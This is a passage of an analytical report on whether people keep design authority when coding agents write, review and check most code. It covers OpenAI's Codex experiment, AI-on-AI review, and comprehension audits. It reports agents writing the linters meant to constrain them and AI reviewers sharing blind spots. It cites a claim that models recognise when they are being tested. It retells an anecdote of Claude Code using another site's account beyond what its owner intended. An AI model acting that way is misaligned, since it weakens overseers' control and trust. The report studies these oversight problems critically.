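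Automated review can explain part of the fall in human comments. If an AI reviewer has already caught the misspelt names, the comments that disappeared may have been mostly about those, and little was lost. But automated review doesn't explain the changes that no human looked at. And when a human reviewer leaves no comments, it is still unclear whether she understood the change or trusted the AI.

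It also matters which changes people skip. A sensible company would let AI approve documentation updates and have its engineers review changes to permission rules. He and colleagues sorted the pull requests by type and found that maintenance, such as tests, documentation and routine updates, made up about a sixth of them and grew at about the same rate as the rest. Maintenance alone therefore can't account for the third that no human reviewed. But the researchers couldn't classify a third of all pull requests, so the company may have chosen what to skip more carefully than these figures suggest.

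Counting how often principals overrule their agents, as Aghion and Tirole suggest, doesn't resolve the question either. The share of pull requests that the company merged fell from 91% to 85%, which might mean that reviewers rejected more of them or that authors abandoned more. Authors lose little work by abandoning code that an agent wrote in ten minutes. A reviewer who changes one rule in a pull request and merges the rest has also overruled the agent, but without lowering the merge rate.

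None of these studies tested whether reviewers could name an alternative to what they approved. A researcher could test this by asking reviewers, right after an approval, what happens if a refund goes through but its confirmation gets lost. A researcher could also plant a working but unwanted default in some pull requests and count how many reviewers object. Without tests like these, this company's silent approvals are equally hard to interpret before the surge (50% of changes) and after it (47%).

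## Steering by goals and rules when agents also write the checks

People can control what software does without reading its code. If a shop decides in advance that its agent may never repeat a refund, and a program rejects any change that breaks this rule, the shop still controls whether refunds can repeat, even if nobody reads the retry code. On this view, authority has moved to the people who set the goals, boundaries and tests that each change must pass, so the shrinking share of changes that human reviewers comment on is weak evidence about who decides what the software does.

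### The case for deciding once

Rules can give people more control than review did. Suppose a reviewer notices seven out of every ten network calls that lack a time limit. If she has a program reject every call without one, it catches all ten and she no longer has to look for them. She chose the rule, knows what happens without it, and can drop it whenever she wants. She meets all four conditions for design authority over time limits.

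People have long run large projects this way. In Latent Space's *Extreme Harness Engineering for Token Billionaires*, a podcast interview from April 2026, the OpenAI engineer Ryan Lopopolo compares himself to the technical lead of a 500-person organisation. Such a lead can't have an opinion on every change, so he reads a sample to see where people are struggling. The architect who chose a courtyard and left the sockets to her staff is in much the same position. If people use rules to settle the decisions they care about, most of the decisions left to agents are ones that matter less to them, such as where the sockets go.

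The argument assumes that people really choose the rules and that the checks really enforce them. Lopopolo's team at OpenAI tested both assumptions harder than most teams have.

### OpenAI's experiment

In late August 2025, the team started a product in an empty repository and banned its members from writing any of the code, so Codex wrote all of it. According to Lopopolo, five months later the repository held about a million lines and the team had merged roughly 1,500 pull requests. Three engineers did most of this, and the team later grew to seven. He estimates that writing the code by hand would have taken ten times as long, though nobody built a handwritten version to compare.

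In his own account, he doesn't say what the product was, only that it had daily users inside OpenAI and some testers outside. In the podcast he describes a desktop app from the group that develops new products for Frontier, OpenAI's platform for companies that want to deploy agents. ZenML's *Zero Human-Written Code* (2026), a software vendor's summary of one of his talks, calls it an agent that does the work of a data analyst. Tessl's *OpenAI's Framework for Shipping Code at 70 PRs/Week* (2026), another vendor's write-up, says he worked on an early version of what became the Codex app. The two descriptions don't quite match, but either would mean the product was an agent system, which makes the experiment more relevant here than most evidence about AI-written code.

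The vendors also disagree with OpenAI about speed. Lopopolo reports an average of 3.5 pull requests per engineer per day, while both vendors report 3.5 per week, rising to 70 with later models. The daily figure must be right, because three engineers at 3.5 a week would have merged only about 230 in five months. The rise to 70 a week is therefore three- or fourfold, which is still large but far less than the twentyfold rise the vendors' figures imply.

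An engineer on the team describes a task in a prompt. Codex writes the change, reviews it, requests reviews from other agents, responds to their comments and repeats this until they approve. It often merges the result itself. People may review a pull request but don't have to, and Lopopolo told Latent Space that most human review now happens after the merge. At this pace, the team could hardly have read all the code before merging it. At 400 lines an hour, reading a million lines once would take 2,500 hours, and three people working 40-hour weeks have about 2,600 hours in five months.

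Lopopolo says that for the first month and a half he was ten times slower than he would have been writing the code by hand. When Codex failed at something, the engineers asked which tool or instruction it lacked, then had Codex write that too.

### Layers, rules and recorded plans

The team divided each part of the app, such as its settings, into six layers: types, config, repo, service, runtime and UI (the user interface). Code may depend on other layers in one direction only, so two layers can't depend on each other. Anything that every part needs, such as login, enters through one shared interface. Linters (programs that scan code for forbidden patterns) and tests of the code's structure reject changes that break these rules. Lopopolo says companies usually put off such a strict architecture until they have hundreds of engineers. His team of seven may therefore have had more say over the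 large-scale structure of its product than most teams of that size.

Codex can choose its own methods within the boundaries. For instance, the team requires it to check the form of any data that enters the system but didn't specify how. Codex seems to favor a library called Zod.

The team also turns its members' preferences into rules. When a missing time limit caused an alert, Lopopolo told Codex to add one and to update the project's documentation to require time limits on all network calls. The documentation then guides the agents that write code and the agents that review it. If written guidance doesn't work, the team has Codex build the rule into a linter, whose error messages include instructions for fixing the mistake.

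Codex copies whatever patterns it finds in the repository, including bad ones, and the engineers used to spend every Friday cleaning up. They replaced most of that work with what they call "golden principles" and background Codex tasks that look for violations and propose repairs. According to Tessl, a person gives each proposal a thumbs up or down, and the next run takes that rating into account. Lopopolo wanted to avoid giving the same feedback twice.

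Engineers can also steer Codex by setting goals. Codex can launch the app, read its logs and measure how long things take, so an engineer can ask for the service to start in under 800 milliseconds without specifying how. Codex tries a change, measures again and repeats until it meets the target. The engineer chooses the target and can check the result without reading the code.

For complex work, the team keeps a plan in the repository with a log of progress and decisions. The log addresses a weakness of coding agents described earlier, where an engineer finds a retry limit of five and can't tell whether anyone chose it. ZenML reports that people still reviewed complex plans and the definitions of interfaces between components before the merge, because a vague plan leads to poor results. If so, the podcast's description of the project as "0% human review" is misleading, and the team reserved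 its reading time for the documents with the most design decisions per line. A person also starts each release, and the team requires a human-approved smoke test, a quick trial of the app's main functions, before distributing it.

Agents also made some decisions easier to reverse. After a new model proved less likely to wait for slow builds, the team limited builds to one minute. It then went through three replacement build systems within about a week and kept the last. Lopopolo said he wouldn't expect to manage that in a codebase "where people have opinions". But the change was easy partly because nobody was attached to the old design, and the team made it to accommodate a model's behavior.

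### What Codex wrote as well

OpenAI's account also contains the best evidence that human authority did not simply move up a level. Codex wrote the product and most of the checks that were supposed to constrain Codex.

| Part of the project | What people decided | What Codex did |
|---|---|---|
| Context file | That it should be a map of about 100 lines, after a long manual failed | Wrote the first version |
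| Layers | That the layers are fixed and dependencies run one way | Wrote the linters that enforce this |
| Evaluations | What users need, as acceptance criteria | Wrote the software that runs the evaluations |
| Review | How strict the reviewing agents should be | Wrote the review comments and the replies |
| Design history | That complex work needs a recorded plan | Wrote the record |

People made real decisions in every row, but mostly about what kind of check to have. For example, the agent that wrote a change at first accepted every comment from the reviewing agents, and the reviews sometimes never ended. The team then told the reviewers to lean towards merging and to leave out minor problems, and allowed the writing agent to push back. Lopopolo admitted to Latent Space that the team never really defined the cut-off for a minor problem. The reviewing agent therefore decides what counts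 as minor, and if it classes a missing log entry that way, nobody will hear about it.

Codex also decides when to ask for help. By February 2026 it could take a feature from prompt to merge, involving a person only when the work required judgment. In the refund example, the shop's developer was wrong about whether a retry rule required judgment, and a coding agent that sees a routine repair has no reason to interrupt anyone.

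The team members sometimes lost track of the code. Lopopolo said that he had "zero idea" when somebody replaced the connection between Codex and the app with a small program of their own. His own tool kept working, and it worked better than before. A person had still made this decision, because a teammate had asked for the new connection. The team holds a 45-minute meeting every day to spread such knowledge, but people can only share what they know, so a default that Codex picked without comment would never come up.

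### Choosing a rule and writing the code that enforces it

A person can choose a rule without writing the code that enforces it, so Codex didn't necessarily choose the architecture just because it wrote the linters. But the linters, rather than the documented rules, determine which changes get through.

Suppose an engineer requires all network calls to have a time limit, and Codex writes a linter to enforce the rule. The linter looks for calls to the app's standard network function and rejects any without a limit. The engineer believes her rule is enforced, but the linter misses calls made through other libraries and accepts a limit of 24 hours, which she would never allow.

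She can find this out without reading the linter by writing ten violations of the rule, including a few odd ones, and seeing how many the linter rejects. This takes perhaps half an hour, and the result holds until somebody changes the linter. If she asks Codex to write the violations instead, it may produce only calls to the standard function, for the same reason that its linter checks only for those. Her authority over the rule depends on a small amount of checking that is independent of the system being checked. OpenAI's account doesn't rule out that the team did this.

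People may not have chosen all the rules, either. According to ZenML, the clean-up system began with a list of 100 to 150 comments on good practice, written by both engineers and agents. OpenAI's agents also search the records of the team's sessions every day for improvements to put into the repository. The team approves most clean-up changes in under a minute. If an engineer approves a proposed improvement that quickly instead of considering it, an agent's habit may become a rule for every later change without a person having decided that it should.

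Even the goals sometimes come from the code. Lopopolo told Tessl that his team found it easier to have agents produce the code first, refine it together and then extract a specification from the result. People often don't know what they want until they see it, so this may well lead to better products. But the specification then includes whatever the agent chose and nobody objected to, in the same form as the choices people made. The team used this method for Symphony, its system for managing large numbers of coding agents. The model also chose Symphony's programming language, Elixir, and Lopopolo didn't think it mattered whether he could write it himself.

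The bigger limit is that people write rules about things they have noticed, so rules are better at preventing recurring mistakes than at guiding one-off choices that work. The time-limit rule followed an alert, and the Friday clean-ups dealt with code that engineers had seen and disliked. In the refund example, nothing fails and no alert goes off, so nobody would think of a rule until the accountant found the double payments. A choice that never causes visible harm, such as how much the log keeps, might never get a rule.

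Böckeler found that the measures in OpenAI's account all served the internal quality of the code, and she saw no verification that the product does what it should. That seems slightly harsh, since Codex does run the app, reproduce bugs and record videos of its repairs. But Codex checks those repairs against its own interpretation of the request, and a smoke test of the main functions would be unlikely to reveal a refund that goes out twice after a lost confirmation. Böckeler also pointed out that OpenAI has an interest in persuading people that AI can maintain code.

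The experiment also lasted only five months, and Lopopolo writes that the team doesn't know how well the architecture of a fully agent-written system will hold up over years, or where human judgment adds the most. The models improved several times during the experiment, so we can't tell how much of its success came from the rules. How well agents obey structural rules is a separate question, which this report covers with the evidence on working software.

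### When a second AI check adds assurance

OpenAI's team, Anthropic and many smaller developers rely on agents to review the work of other agents. As described earlier, copies of one model add less than independent reviewers would. How much less depends on how often the copies miss the same errors.

As a made-up example, suppose 100 of 1,000 changes contain a design choice the team would reject if they knew about it. Each AI reviewer catches 60 of those 100 and never objects to a harmless change. The table shows how many unwanted choices get past all the reviewers.

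| AI reviewers | Misses independent | 30 blind spots in common | Misses identical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 2 | 16 | 31 | 40 |
| 4 | 3 | 30 | 40 |

A team can't tell from two approvals whether its reviewers miss bad choices independently or miss the same ones. The second approval lowers the share of bad choices among approved changes from 4.3% to 1.7% if the misses are independent, but leaves it at 4.3% if they are identical.

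The middle column is probably closer to real life. It assumes that every copy of the model misses the same 30 choices, for instance because the model treats repeating a failed call as normal, and that each copy also misses ten of the other 70 by chance. Adding copies soon eliminates the chance misses, but a company with a hundred reviewers could still ship the 30 choices that every copy misses.

A team can make the reviewer less likely to miss the same errors as the writer by giving it something the writer didn't have. A reviewer with the payment company's documentation may catch repeated refunds even if it runs on the same model. An agent that runs the code against a stand-in payment service that pays and then loses the confirmation may catch them too. A linter also helps, even one that Codex wrote, because it applies the same test to every change, however persuasively the change is described.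 Lichtenberg reports that the Claude instances that review code at Anthropic have distinct personas. A persona that looks only for security flaws might spot things that a general reviewer misses, but it has the same training and perhaps the same blind spots.

Anthropic found that its automated reviewer, which uses Claude, would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past claude.ai incidents. All of those bugs had got past the checks in place at the time. A reviewer that missed everything those checks missed would have caught none of them, so the finding is some evidence that Claude's misses differ from theirs to a useful degree.

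The finding is weaker evidence about the company's present situation, because Anthropic describes the bugs as its engineers' mistakes and Claude now writes most of the code. Claude caught a third of the bugs that people missed, but it might catch a different share of those that Claude missed. The company could measure that share by repeating the analysis on incidents that began with Claude-written code. Both analyses would still count only bugs and leave out choices that work but that people didn't want. Cherny told Lichtenberg's colleague that the reviewing Claudes catch "pretty much every bug", but this was an impression rather than a measurement, and he may have been describing a more thorough and more expensive form of review.

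Outside the AI companies, AI review of AI-written code is still the exception. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, identified 2.8 million pull requests by coding agents in public projects from January 2024 to April 2026. They recognised agents by the standard phrases agents leave in their text and by vendor-controlled accounts. An AI reviewer had looked at 248,641 of the pull requests, or 8.8%. That is far below the share that Duma and colleagues found in projects with at least 100 stars, probably because most public projects are small and review very little. The number of agent pull requests reviewed by AI grew from fewer than 100 in the first quarter of 2025 to more than 80,000 in the third.

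In about five out of six cases, the same product wrote the change and reviewed it, but the share varied widely between products. Among changes that got any AI review, Copilot reviewed 95.7% of its own and Codex reviewed 54.1% of its own, while other companies' products reviewed nearly all of those written by Claude Code and Cursor.

Selvanayagam and Ghaleb's study can't show that Copilot's changes get worse checks than Claude Code's. It sorted reviews by product, but two products may use the same underlying model, and one product may use several. It also measured how reviewers behave rather than what they catch. Three of the four products that both write and review code left 58% to 65% more comments per pull request on their own changes. Most of that difference came from a few pull requests with very many comments, and more comments aren't necessarily better ones. The median wait for a first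 AI review was 1.2 minutes when a different product had written the code and 4.7 minutes when the same product had.

One comparison looked at a single reviewer's comments on different agents' code. The reviewer, CodeRabbit, is a product that only reviews code, and it labels its comments by type. Suggestions to restructure working code made up 35.0% of its comments on Claude Code's changes and 10.5% on Copilot's. This doesn't show that CodeRabbit treats the two agents differently, because they may write different kinds of code or get different kinds of tasks. Even so, a team can't rely on a reviewer's record on one agent's code to predict how it will do on another's.

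A better test would be to plant the same set of working but unwanted defaults in changes by several agents, then count how many each reviewer objects to alone and how many the reviewers object to in combination. The counts would show how much a second reviewer adds, which a company needs to know before it lets two approvals replace a person's review.

### When another Claude writes the prompt

If people steer through goals, it matters who states the goals. In February 2026, Cherny wrote that Anthropic was still hiring engineers because someone has to "prompt the Claudes," talk to customers, coordinate with other teams and decide what to build next (quoted in Willison, 2026). By June, as described earlier, another Claude was doing the prompting in most Claude Code sessions.

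So Claude had largely taken over the first of his four human tasks within four months. It was also doing part of the fourth, looking through bug reports, Slack messages and Twitter posts for features to build. Willison (2026) reports in *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* that Claude's Slack integration now lands 65% of the team's product engineering pull requests.

People may still set the goals. When an engineer asks for a large migration, the main Claude divides the job and writes prompts for the others, much as a manager passes on a director's instructions. "My job is to write loops," Cherny said in a clip that rentierdigital.xyz quotes, meaning programs that prompt Claude and work out what it should do. Someone who writes such a loop decides which sources it searches, how often it runs and when it stops, but not what it asks for on a given run. One Claude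 might now send another a request for "a retry when a tool call fails", so no person has a chance to notice what the request leaves unspecified until the pull request arrives.

On 17 July 2026, Cherny posted a description of how engineering teams adopt AI. rentierdigital.xyz's *What Is Your AI Maturity Level?* summarises its five steps.

| Step | How people work |
|---|---|
| 0. Gated | AI touches nothing important |
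| 1. Assisted | One person works with one agent and makes every decision |
| 2. Parallel | One person runs five to ten agents at once |
| 3. Supervised autonomy | Agents review each other's work and routine changes merge automatically; people handle exceptions |
| 4. AI-native | People state what they intend for over 1,000 agents, and look at outcomes instead of code |

Step 3 matches the stage where Cherny placed Anthropic that month. In the blog's reading, each step also adds safeguards, such as limits on what agents may do without asking. The scale therefore fits the view that authority moves up, and step 4 is almost a definition of it. But the scale measures how much work agents do without supervision. A team could reach step 4 whether it chose its rules and tests carefully or let its agents choose those too.

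The blog's own example shows what can go wrong at step 3. Its writer managed several websites and never let their accounts overlap, but he hadn't written this down because it seemed too obvious. Claude Code, working with few restrictions, found a more efficient way to do a task by using another site's account, and a single clean change ended months of separation. The story is an anecdote, and it isn't entirely clear how closely it follows real events. In it, the writer could have set and enforced a rule, but he didn't realize he needed to write it down. He suggests putting such constraints in the context file, which would have helped here, but people can list only the assumptions they know they are making.

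### What the architects would keep for people

In July 2026, 22 software practitioners and academics discussed the same problem for 90 minutes at a conference in Germany. *What Will Remain Human in Software Architecture?*, the report on their session, records strong agreement that people should continue to make architectural decisions, be accountable, and write the rules that agents work under. These are the opinions of people who care about architecture and presumably want it to remain a human job. Twelve of the 18 who filled in a questionnaire were academics, and the median participant had five years of experience in architecture.

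One participant's team has a rules document that "only humans can touch". It has to be short and precise because both developers and agents must follow it. OpenAI, by contrast, had an agent write its first context file. But OpenAI found that a file of about 100 lines works better than a long manual, and a person can write that much in an afternoon. Writing it also makes the person consider what belongs there, which they might not do if they were approving a draft. The same reasoning applies to the list of violations used to test a linter, but much less to the linter itself.

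The participants would decide how closely to supervise an agent by how critical a decision was, meaning both how uncertain it was and how hard it would be to change later. One of them was content not to know how a component worked inside as long as it was well contained and its behaviour could be measured from outside. That is a sensible way to use limited attention, and it fits Böckeler's later remark that a good harness should direct human input to where it matters most, without necessarily trying to eliminate it. But somebody first has to recognise that a decision is critical, which is hard when it looks minor, as a decision about a retry handler can.

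Another participant worried that if an AI proposes a solution that works, an architect who hasn't studied the problem may never learn how many alternatives there were. Approvals don't necessarily help, because people who are often asked for confirmation start to agree without thinking, as they do with cookie banners. The researchers call this "fly-by approval". People could easily start giving an agent's proposed rules a thumbs up in the same way.

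The group also noticed that nobody knows how to assess a harness directly. People judge it by the resulting software, but good software may result from an easy task or a capable model. A team with a large gap in its rules can keep getting good results until a new model makes a choice the old one never made.

People who build apps by describing them to an AI tool don't design the architecture, but the app still has one. "Whoever did the harness, did the architecture," one participant said. At OpenAI, the people who wanted the product also shaped the harness. Others may adopt an existing one. Böckeler imagined teams starting from ready-made harnesses, as many now start from templates. Lopopolo told Latent Space that some readers gave Codex a link to his article and asked it to make their project work the same way, with results he called "wildly effective". A team that does this gets fixed layers,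 linters and review rules within a day. It can change any of them, but so far it has decided only to copy OpenAI, and Codex has decided how to apply OpenAI's approach to the project.

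## Understanding as a condition of design authority

A team that copies OpenAI's layers and linters can read every rule it has adopted without knowing why the layers come in that order, or what another order would have made easier. How much a person must understand to decide a design, rather than just approve it, depends on the decision. For an isolated choice, such as how many results a search page shows, a minute's explanation is enough. If the choice affects the whole program, she may need to understand the program itself, and there is an old argument that she can't gain that understanding by reading.

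### Naur's argument

Peter Naur, a Danish computer scientist, argued in his 1985 essay *Programming as Theory Building* that the main product of programming is a theory in the minds of the programmers, and that the code and documents are secondary. He took the word "theory" from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, who held that someone with a theory can do a thing intelligently and also explain it, answer questions about it and argue for it. A programmer who has the theory of a program can say which part of the world each piece deals with, explain why it is built that way, and see how to meet a new demand within the existing design.

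Naur's main example is a compiler that one group wrote and a second group set out to extend to a slightly larger language. The second group had the annotated code, written discussions of the design and the first group's advice, but several of its proposals were patches that would have ruined the compiler's simplicity. The first group saw this at once and suggested simple changes that used the compiler's existing structure. Other programmers later maintained the compiler without the first group's guidance, and after some years the original structure was still visible but largely ineffective.

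Naur concluded that a program dies when the team that holds its theory breaks up, even if the program keeps running. He thought nobody could rebuild the theory from documents alone, and that a new team might do better to solve the problem from scratch than to revive the old code.

Naur's claim seems too strong. Programmers do take over abandoned projects and change them competently, and Naur relied on cases he knew, without measuring anything. It is easier to accept the weaker claim that documents record what a program does better than why it does it, and are worst at recording the designs its makers rejected. Anyone making later decisions about the program needs to know about those alternatives.

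Design authority doesn't always require the full theory. A shop manager can decide that the software must never issue the same refund twice without knowing how it works. But somebody has to raise the question with her, and the person most likely to notice it is one who knows how the retry code handles payments.

### When the maker is a model

The original programmers in Naur's account remembered their work. A coding agent may relate the parts of a program to one another and give sound reasons for them during a session, but after it ends only the code and any saved records remain. The next session starts from text, as Naur's second group did, but it has no first group to consult.

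A model has some advantages over that second group. It can read a whole project in minutes and reread it before every change, which no person would do. The next session also usually runs on the same model, with the same habits, so it may guess the reasons for the earlier session's choices better than a stranger would. That advantage lasts until the team switches models. But a guess can fit the code perfectly and still be wrong about the reasons, as it could with the refund code.

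The people who direct the agent could hold the theory instead. An engineer who asks why the retry code wraps every tool, rejects the first plan and tests a few unusual cases is building a theory, perhaps a better one than she would have built while worrying about syntax. If she only describes the goal and approves the result, she may build no theory, and her program could already be dead, in Naur's sense, when it is released.

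### An experiment on learning with AI

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomised experiment on whether people still learn when an AI can write the code. The participants were 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. Shen and Tamkin both have ties to Anthropic, which sells coding agents, so the company had little to gain from the result.

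Each participant had up to 35 minutes for two small tasks: writing a timer that prints every second while other functions run, and fetching records while handling missing ones. All had instructions and web search. Half also had a chat assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4o that could see their code and write a full solution on request. The researchers asked participants to work as fast as possible, then gave them a 14-question quiz, to be taken without AI, on Trio's concepts, reading code and finding faults.

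The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of a possible 27. That is about 15 percentage points, although the figure in the paper is 17%, and the averages in Anthropic's summary are 50% and 67%. If AI made no difference, a gap that large would arise by chance in about one in a hundred such experiments. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, which could easily be chance. But all of its members completed the second task, while four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time.

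The gap was widest on questions about finding faults. The median participant without AI ran into three errors during the tasks and had to work out their causes, while the median participant with AI ran into one. People who retyped the assistant's code by hand scored no better than those who pasted it.

Scores varied widely with how people used the assistant, though the way they used it may not have caused the differences. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six groups.

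| What they did with the assistant | People | Average score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Got code from it, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write everything | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
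| Had it find and fix errors again and again | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

The twelve people in the top three rows averaged 69%, about the same as those who had no AI. The twelve in the bottom three averaged 33%. Asking questions may protect learning, but the participants chose their own methods, and people who ask questions may learn more with any tool. The groups are also tiny. Anthropic's summary says this part of the study doesn't establish cause. An experiment that assigned the methods at random could establish whether they affect learning.

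The top row is still interesting because those two people worked almost exactly like the four who had the assistant write everything. Both groups submitted code the assistant wrote, so a count of AI-written lines wouldn't distinguish them. The difference was that the two in the top row asked a few questions afterwards.

*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) similarly argues that two programmers can produce the same work with AI but gain different amounts of skill. It uses observational data on 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website, from 2018 to 2025. Users whose records showed stronger signs of AI use improved more slowly. There was no such link among users who had made the rosters of two elite contests, the ICPC for university students and the IOI for school pupils. The study suggests that qualifying without AI selects for people who use AI alongside practice rather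 than in place of it. In an experiment with logic puzzles, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found that people developed less skill in the short run when the AI's help replaced their own reasoning.

### How far the result reaches experienced engineers

Anthropic's summary describes the participants in the Trio experiment as "mostly junior", but more than half had been coding for at least seven years. The group without AI scored higher at every level of experience, though only four people had three years or less. So experience didn't remove the gap when the material was new.

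The experiment provides little evidence about people working on systems they already know. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) distinguishes using existing skills from forming new ones, and doesn't claim that current evidence proves AI is eroding learning at scale. An engineer who has run payment systems for ten years will probably ask about repeated refunds no matter who writes the code.

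Her general knowledge of payments carries over to a new program, but she still has to learn how that particular program works. If Naur was right, every engineer becomes a learner again with each new program and each large part of an old one that somebody else wrote. When the typical engineer merges eight times as many lines as before and an agent writes most of them, much of her own project is unfamiliar to her. The experiment may therefore be more relevant to experienced engineers than its beginner's task suggests.

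That inference extrapolates a long way, from an hour with a library to years with a codebase. An engineer who is on call for a system has a better reason to learn than someone paid a flat $150. Shen and Tamkin expect coding agents to have a larger effect than a chat assistant because agents require even less participation. The opposite could happen if agents take over routine typing and leave engineers more time for design, and the experiment can't settle which is right.

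Existing knowledge can also fade. *Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 paper by Lisanne Bainbridge that Bodkin and colleagues cite, argued that automation can make a system harder to oversee because operators lose skills they no longer practise. An engineer who knew the payment code thoroughly in 2024 and has since only approved changes to it may be relying on a theory of the program that no longer matches the code.

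### What people at the AI companies say

Some people who build AI systems say this is happening to them. Daniel Selsam, the OpenAI researcher who said he barely looks at raw code, has worked on AI for over fifteen years and was an early developer of Lean, a program for checking mathematical proofs. In a passage from his *Personal Statement on AI Risk* that Bodkin and colleagues quote, he says that "human researchers are losing the ability and the will to take true ownership" of research that models drive. He adds that people throughout the development process increasingly depend on the models even to see what is going on.

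Researchers can lose the ability to understand an experiment, or they can lose the will to. A researcher who can't follow the experiment lacks the knowledge to make decisions about it, while one who could follow it but doesn't bother has handed those decisions over for convenience. More time or better explanations might restore the ability, but not necessarily the will.

An unnamed employee quoted in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that when everything works, they feel that nothing they do matters because the automation is better and faster than they will ever be. On days when everything breaks and they don't understand why, they realise "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". The failure makes them notice that they have lost track, but while the system works, a person with a sound theory of it may see the same results as a person without one.

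Another quotation in the essay may describe part of the cause. Colleagues used to ask each other for small favours, such as help getting a script to run, and each favour created "a little mutual awareness". Asking Claude is faster and leaves nobody owing a favour, but colleagues don't hear the request. In Naur's account, people pass on the theory of a program mostly by working together, so those favours may have spread more understanding than people realised.

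Testimony like this shows that some people have this experience, and that Selsam, a senior researcher, thinks it is widespread, but it can't establish how common it is. Selsam raises the loss of ownership while arguing that AI is dangerous. His main argument is that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, which makes tests a less reliable guide to how they would otherwise behave. Anthropic chose which employees to quote in an essay about how fast its own technology is moving. Long before they had agents, programmers also had days when everything broke and nobody knew why.

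The statements may also understate the problem, because only people who have noticed a gap in their understanding can report one. The developer who asked for a retry would have said everything was fine. Participants in the Trio experiment had some idea of what they had missed. Those in the AI group rated their learning lower than the other group rated theirs, and one admitted to "a lot of gaps". But they had just taken a quiz on the material, and engineers rarely take one after merging a pull request.

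### A threshold for oversight

Lin, Ge and colleagues propose a minimum level of understanding in a 2026 position paper, *Human-Centric AI Requires a Minimum Viable Level of Human Understanding*. As Bodkin and colleagues summarise it, people's oversight declines as automation increases, and is no longer meaningful once their understanding falls below a "Cognitive Integrity Threshold". The paper suggests testing people periodically without AI help and having their institution take corrective action if they fall below the threshold.

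One possible reason for a threshold, rather than a gradual decline, is that a useful objection requires several kinds of understanding at once. Suppose a reviewer can object to a bad default only if she notices the choice, knows a workable alternative and can tell which one suits the product. If she manages each of these nine times in ten, independently, she objects to 73% of bad defaults. At five times in ten, she objects to 12.5%, and at three in ten, to less than 3%. This made-up example has no strict threshold, but the reviewer loses most of her oversight while she still has much of her understanding.

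A single threshold for a person or a company would also hide large differences, because a team may understand one part of its system far better than another.

### Comprehension audits

Bodkin and colleagues turn the general idea into a procedure for the leading AI companies. Outside auditors with access to a company's code and records pick a "contribution", which is any piece of work that changes the company's products or beliefs, such as a completed experiment, a new dataset or a faster training system. A contribution may span hundreds of commits across many pull requests, or hundreds of agent runs. The auditors study it without telling anyone, then call in the people responsible, meaning those who directed the work and accepted the results, however much of it AI did.

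The meeting resembles a thesis examination and lasts perhaps ninety minutes. The contributors get only short notice. They may use an AI assistant to find and display things, but they must do the analysis and answer the questions themselves. The auditors want to know what the contributors understood when they made the contribution, and the contributors must say if an answer relies on something they learned later.

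How deeply they must understand the work depends on the topic. They need deep understanding of the architecture, how the code behaves and the process that led to it, including the main trade-offs. Good familiarity with the findings and the analysis of results is enough. They need the least understanding of the inner workings of trained models, which nobody has to explain beyond what the field as a whole can. A scaffold is ordinary software, so nearly all of an agent system apart from the model would require deep understanding.

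To hand over the code, contributors must explain its edge cases and how it can fail, and state both what they specified and what they got. A team that could state both would know which decisions its coding agent had made without being asked.

The auditors give one of three grades. A pass requires that at least one contributor can adequately answer each question on the topics that need deep understanding. A conditional pass covers gaps in less critical areas, or gaps caused by a colleague's departure, and sets a deadline for closing them. A failure means a critical gap or a pattern of poor understanding in an important area.

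After a failure, the company must hold back anything that depends on the contribution, including versions for internal use, until the team has fixed the problem and the auditors have confirmed the fix. If a unit keeps failing, it loses the right to release anything, and the company must withdraw the affected releases and add safeguards. Teams can appeal, but the restrictions stay in place during the appeal. A team that doesn't hold the meeting in time faces the same restrictions until it does. None of this is supposed to count against individuals in performance reviews.

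The paper includes an invented case that Claude drafted and the researchers edited. A team has a program that tries out many training settings, scores the resulting models and passes the best one to other teams. Coding agents wrote about 70% of it, the tests pass and somebody reviewed every pull request. The team lead explains the design well. Then an auditor asks what happens to a run that stops early, and he replies that the scorer leaves it out. A colleague opens the code and finds that the scorer fills in the missing results with the median of the completed runs, so an unfinished run could be chosen partly on results it never produced. Nobody knows whether that has happened, and the team fails the audit.

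In the second invented case, an engineer gets a strange test result, runs the test again and reports the second result. She doesn't know what caused the first, and her reasons for ignoring it are weak. The team still passes the audit, because she can say what she didn't know and why she didn't investigate. The audit is meant to measure understanding, and the auditors address poor judgement in their recommendations.

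Passing would therefore be good evidence of only one of the four conditions of design authority, knowledge. The team might have understood exactly what its coding agent chose but had no time to change it.

### How many audits it takes

Auditing everything would be far too slow, so the auditors would check a random sample. If a share f of contributions would fail, the chance of finding at least one failure in a sample of n is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. With f at 25% and n at 17, that is 1 − 0.75¹⁷, or about 99%. Bodkin and colleagues give the numbers for other cases.

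| Share that would fail | Audits for a 50% chance of finding one | For a 90% chance | For a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

Seventeen audits a quarter is a modest number, but it would be enough to detect a widespread breakdown of understanding at a company, though not to tell much about how widespread it is. If only 5% of contributions would fail, there would still be a 58% chance of at least one failure in 17 audits, so a single failure is weak evidence of a general breakdown. A company where one contribution in ten would fail could also easily pass all 17.

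The calculation also assumes that an audit always catches a team that doesn't understand its work. In the invented case, the auditor found the gap only by asking a follow-up question. If each audit had only a 50% chance of catching such a team, auditors would need 35 audits instead of 17 for the same 99% chance of catching at least one. The researchers suggest that auditors could also choose some contributions based on warning signs, such as rising output with fewer review comments, while keeping a random sample to measure trends.

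### Objections to the audits

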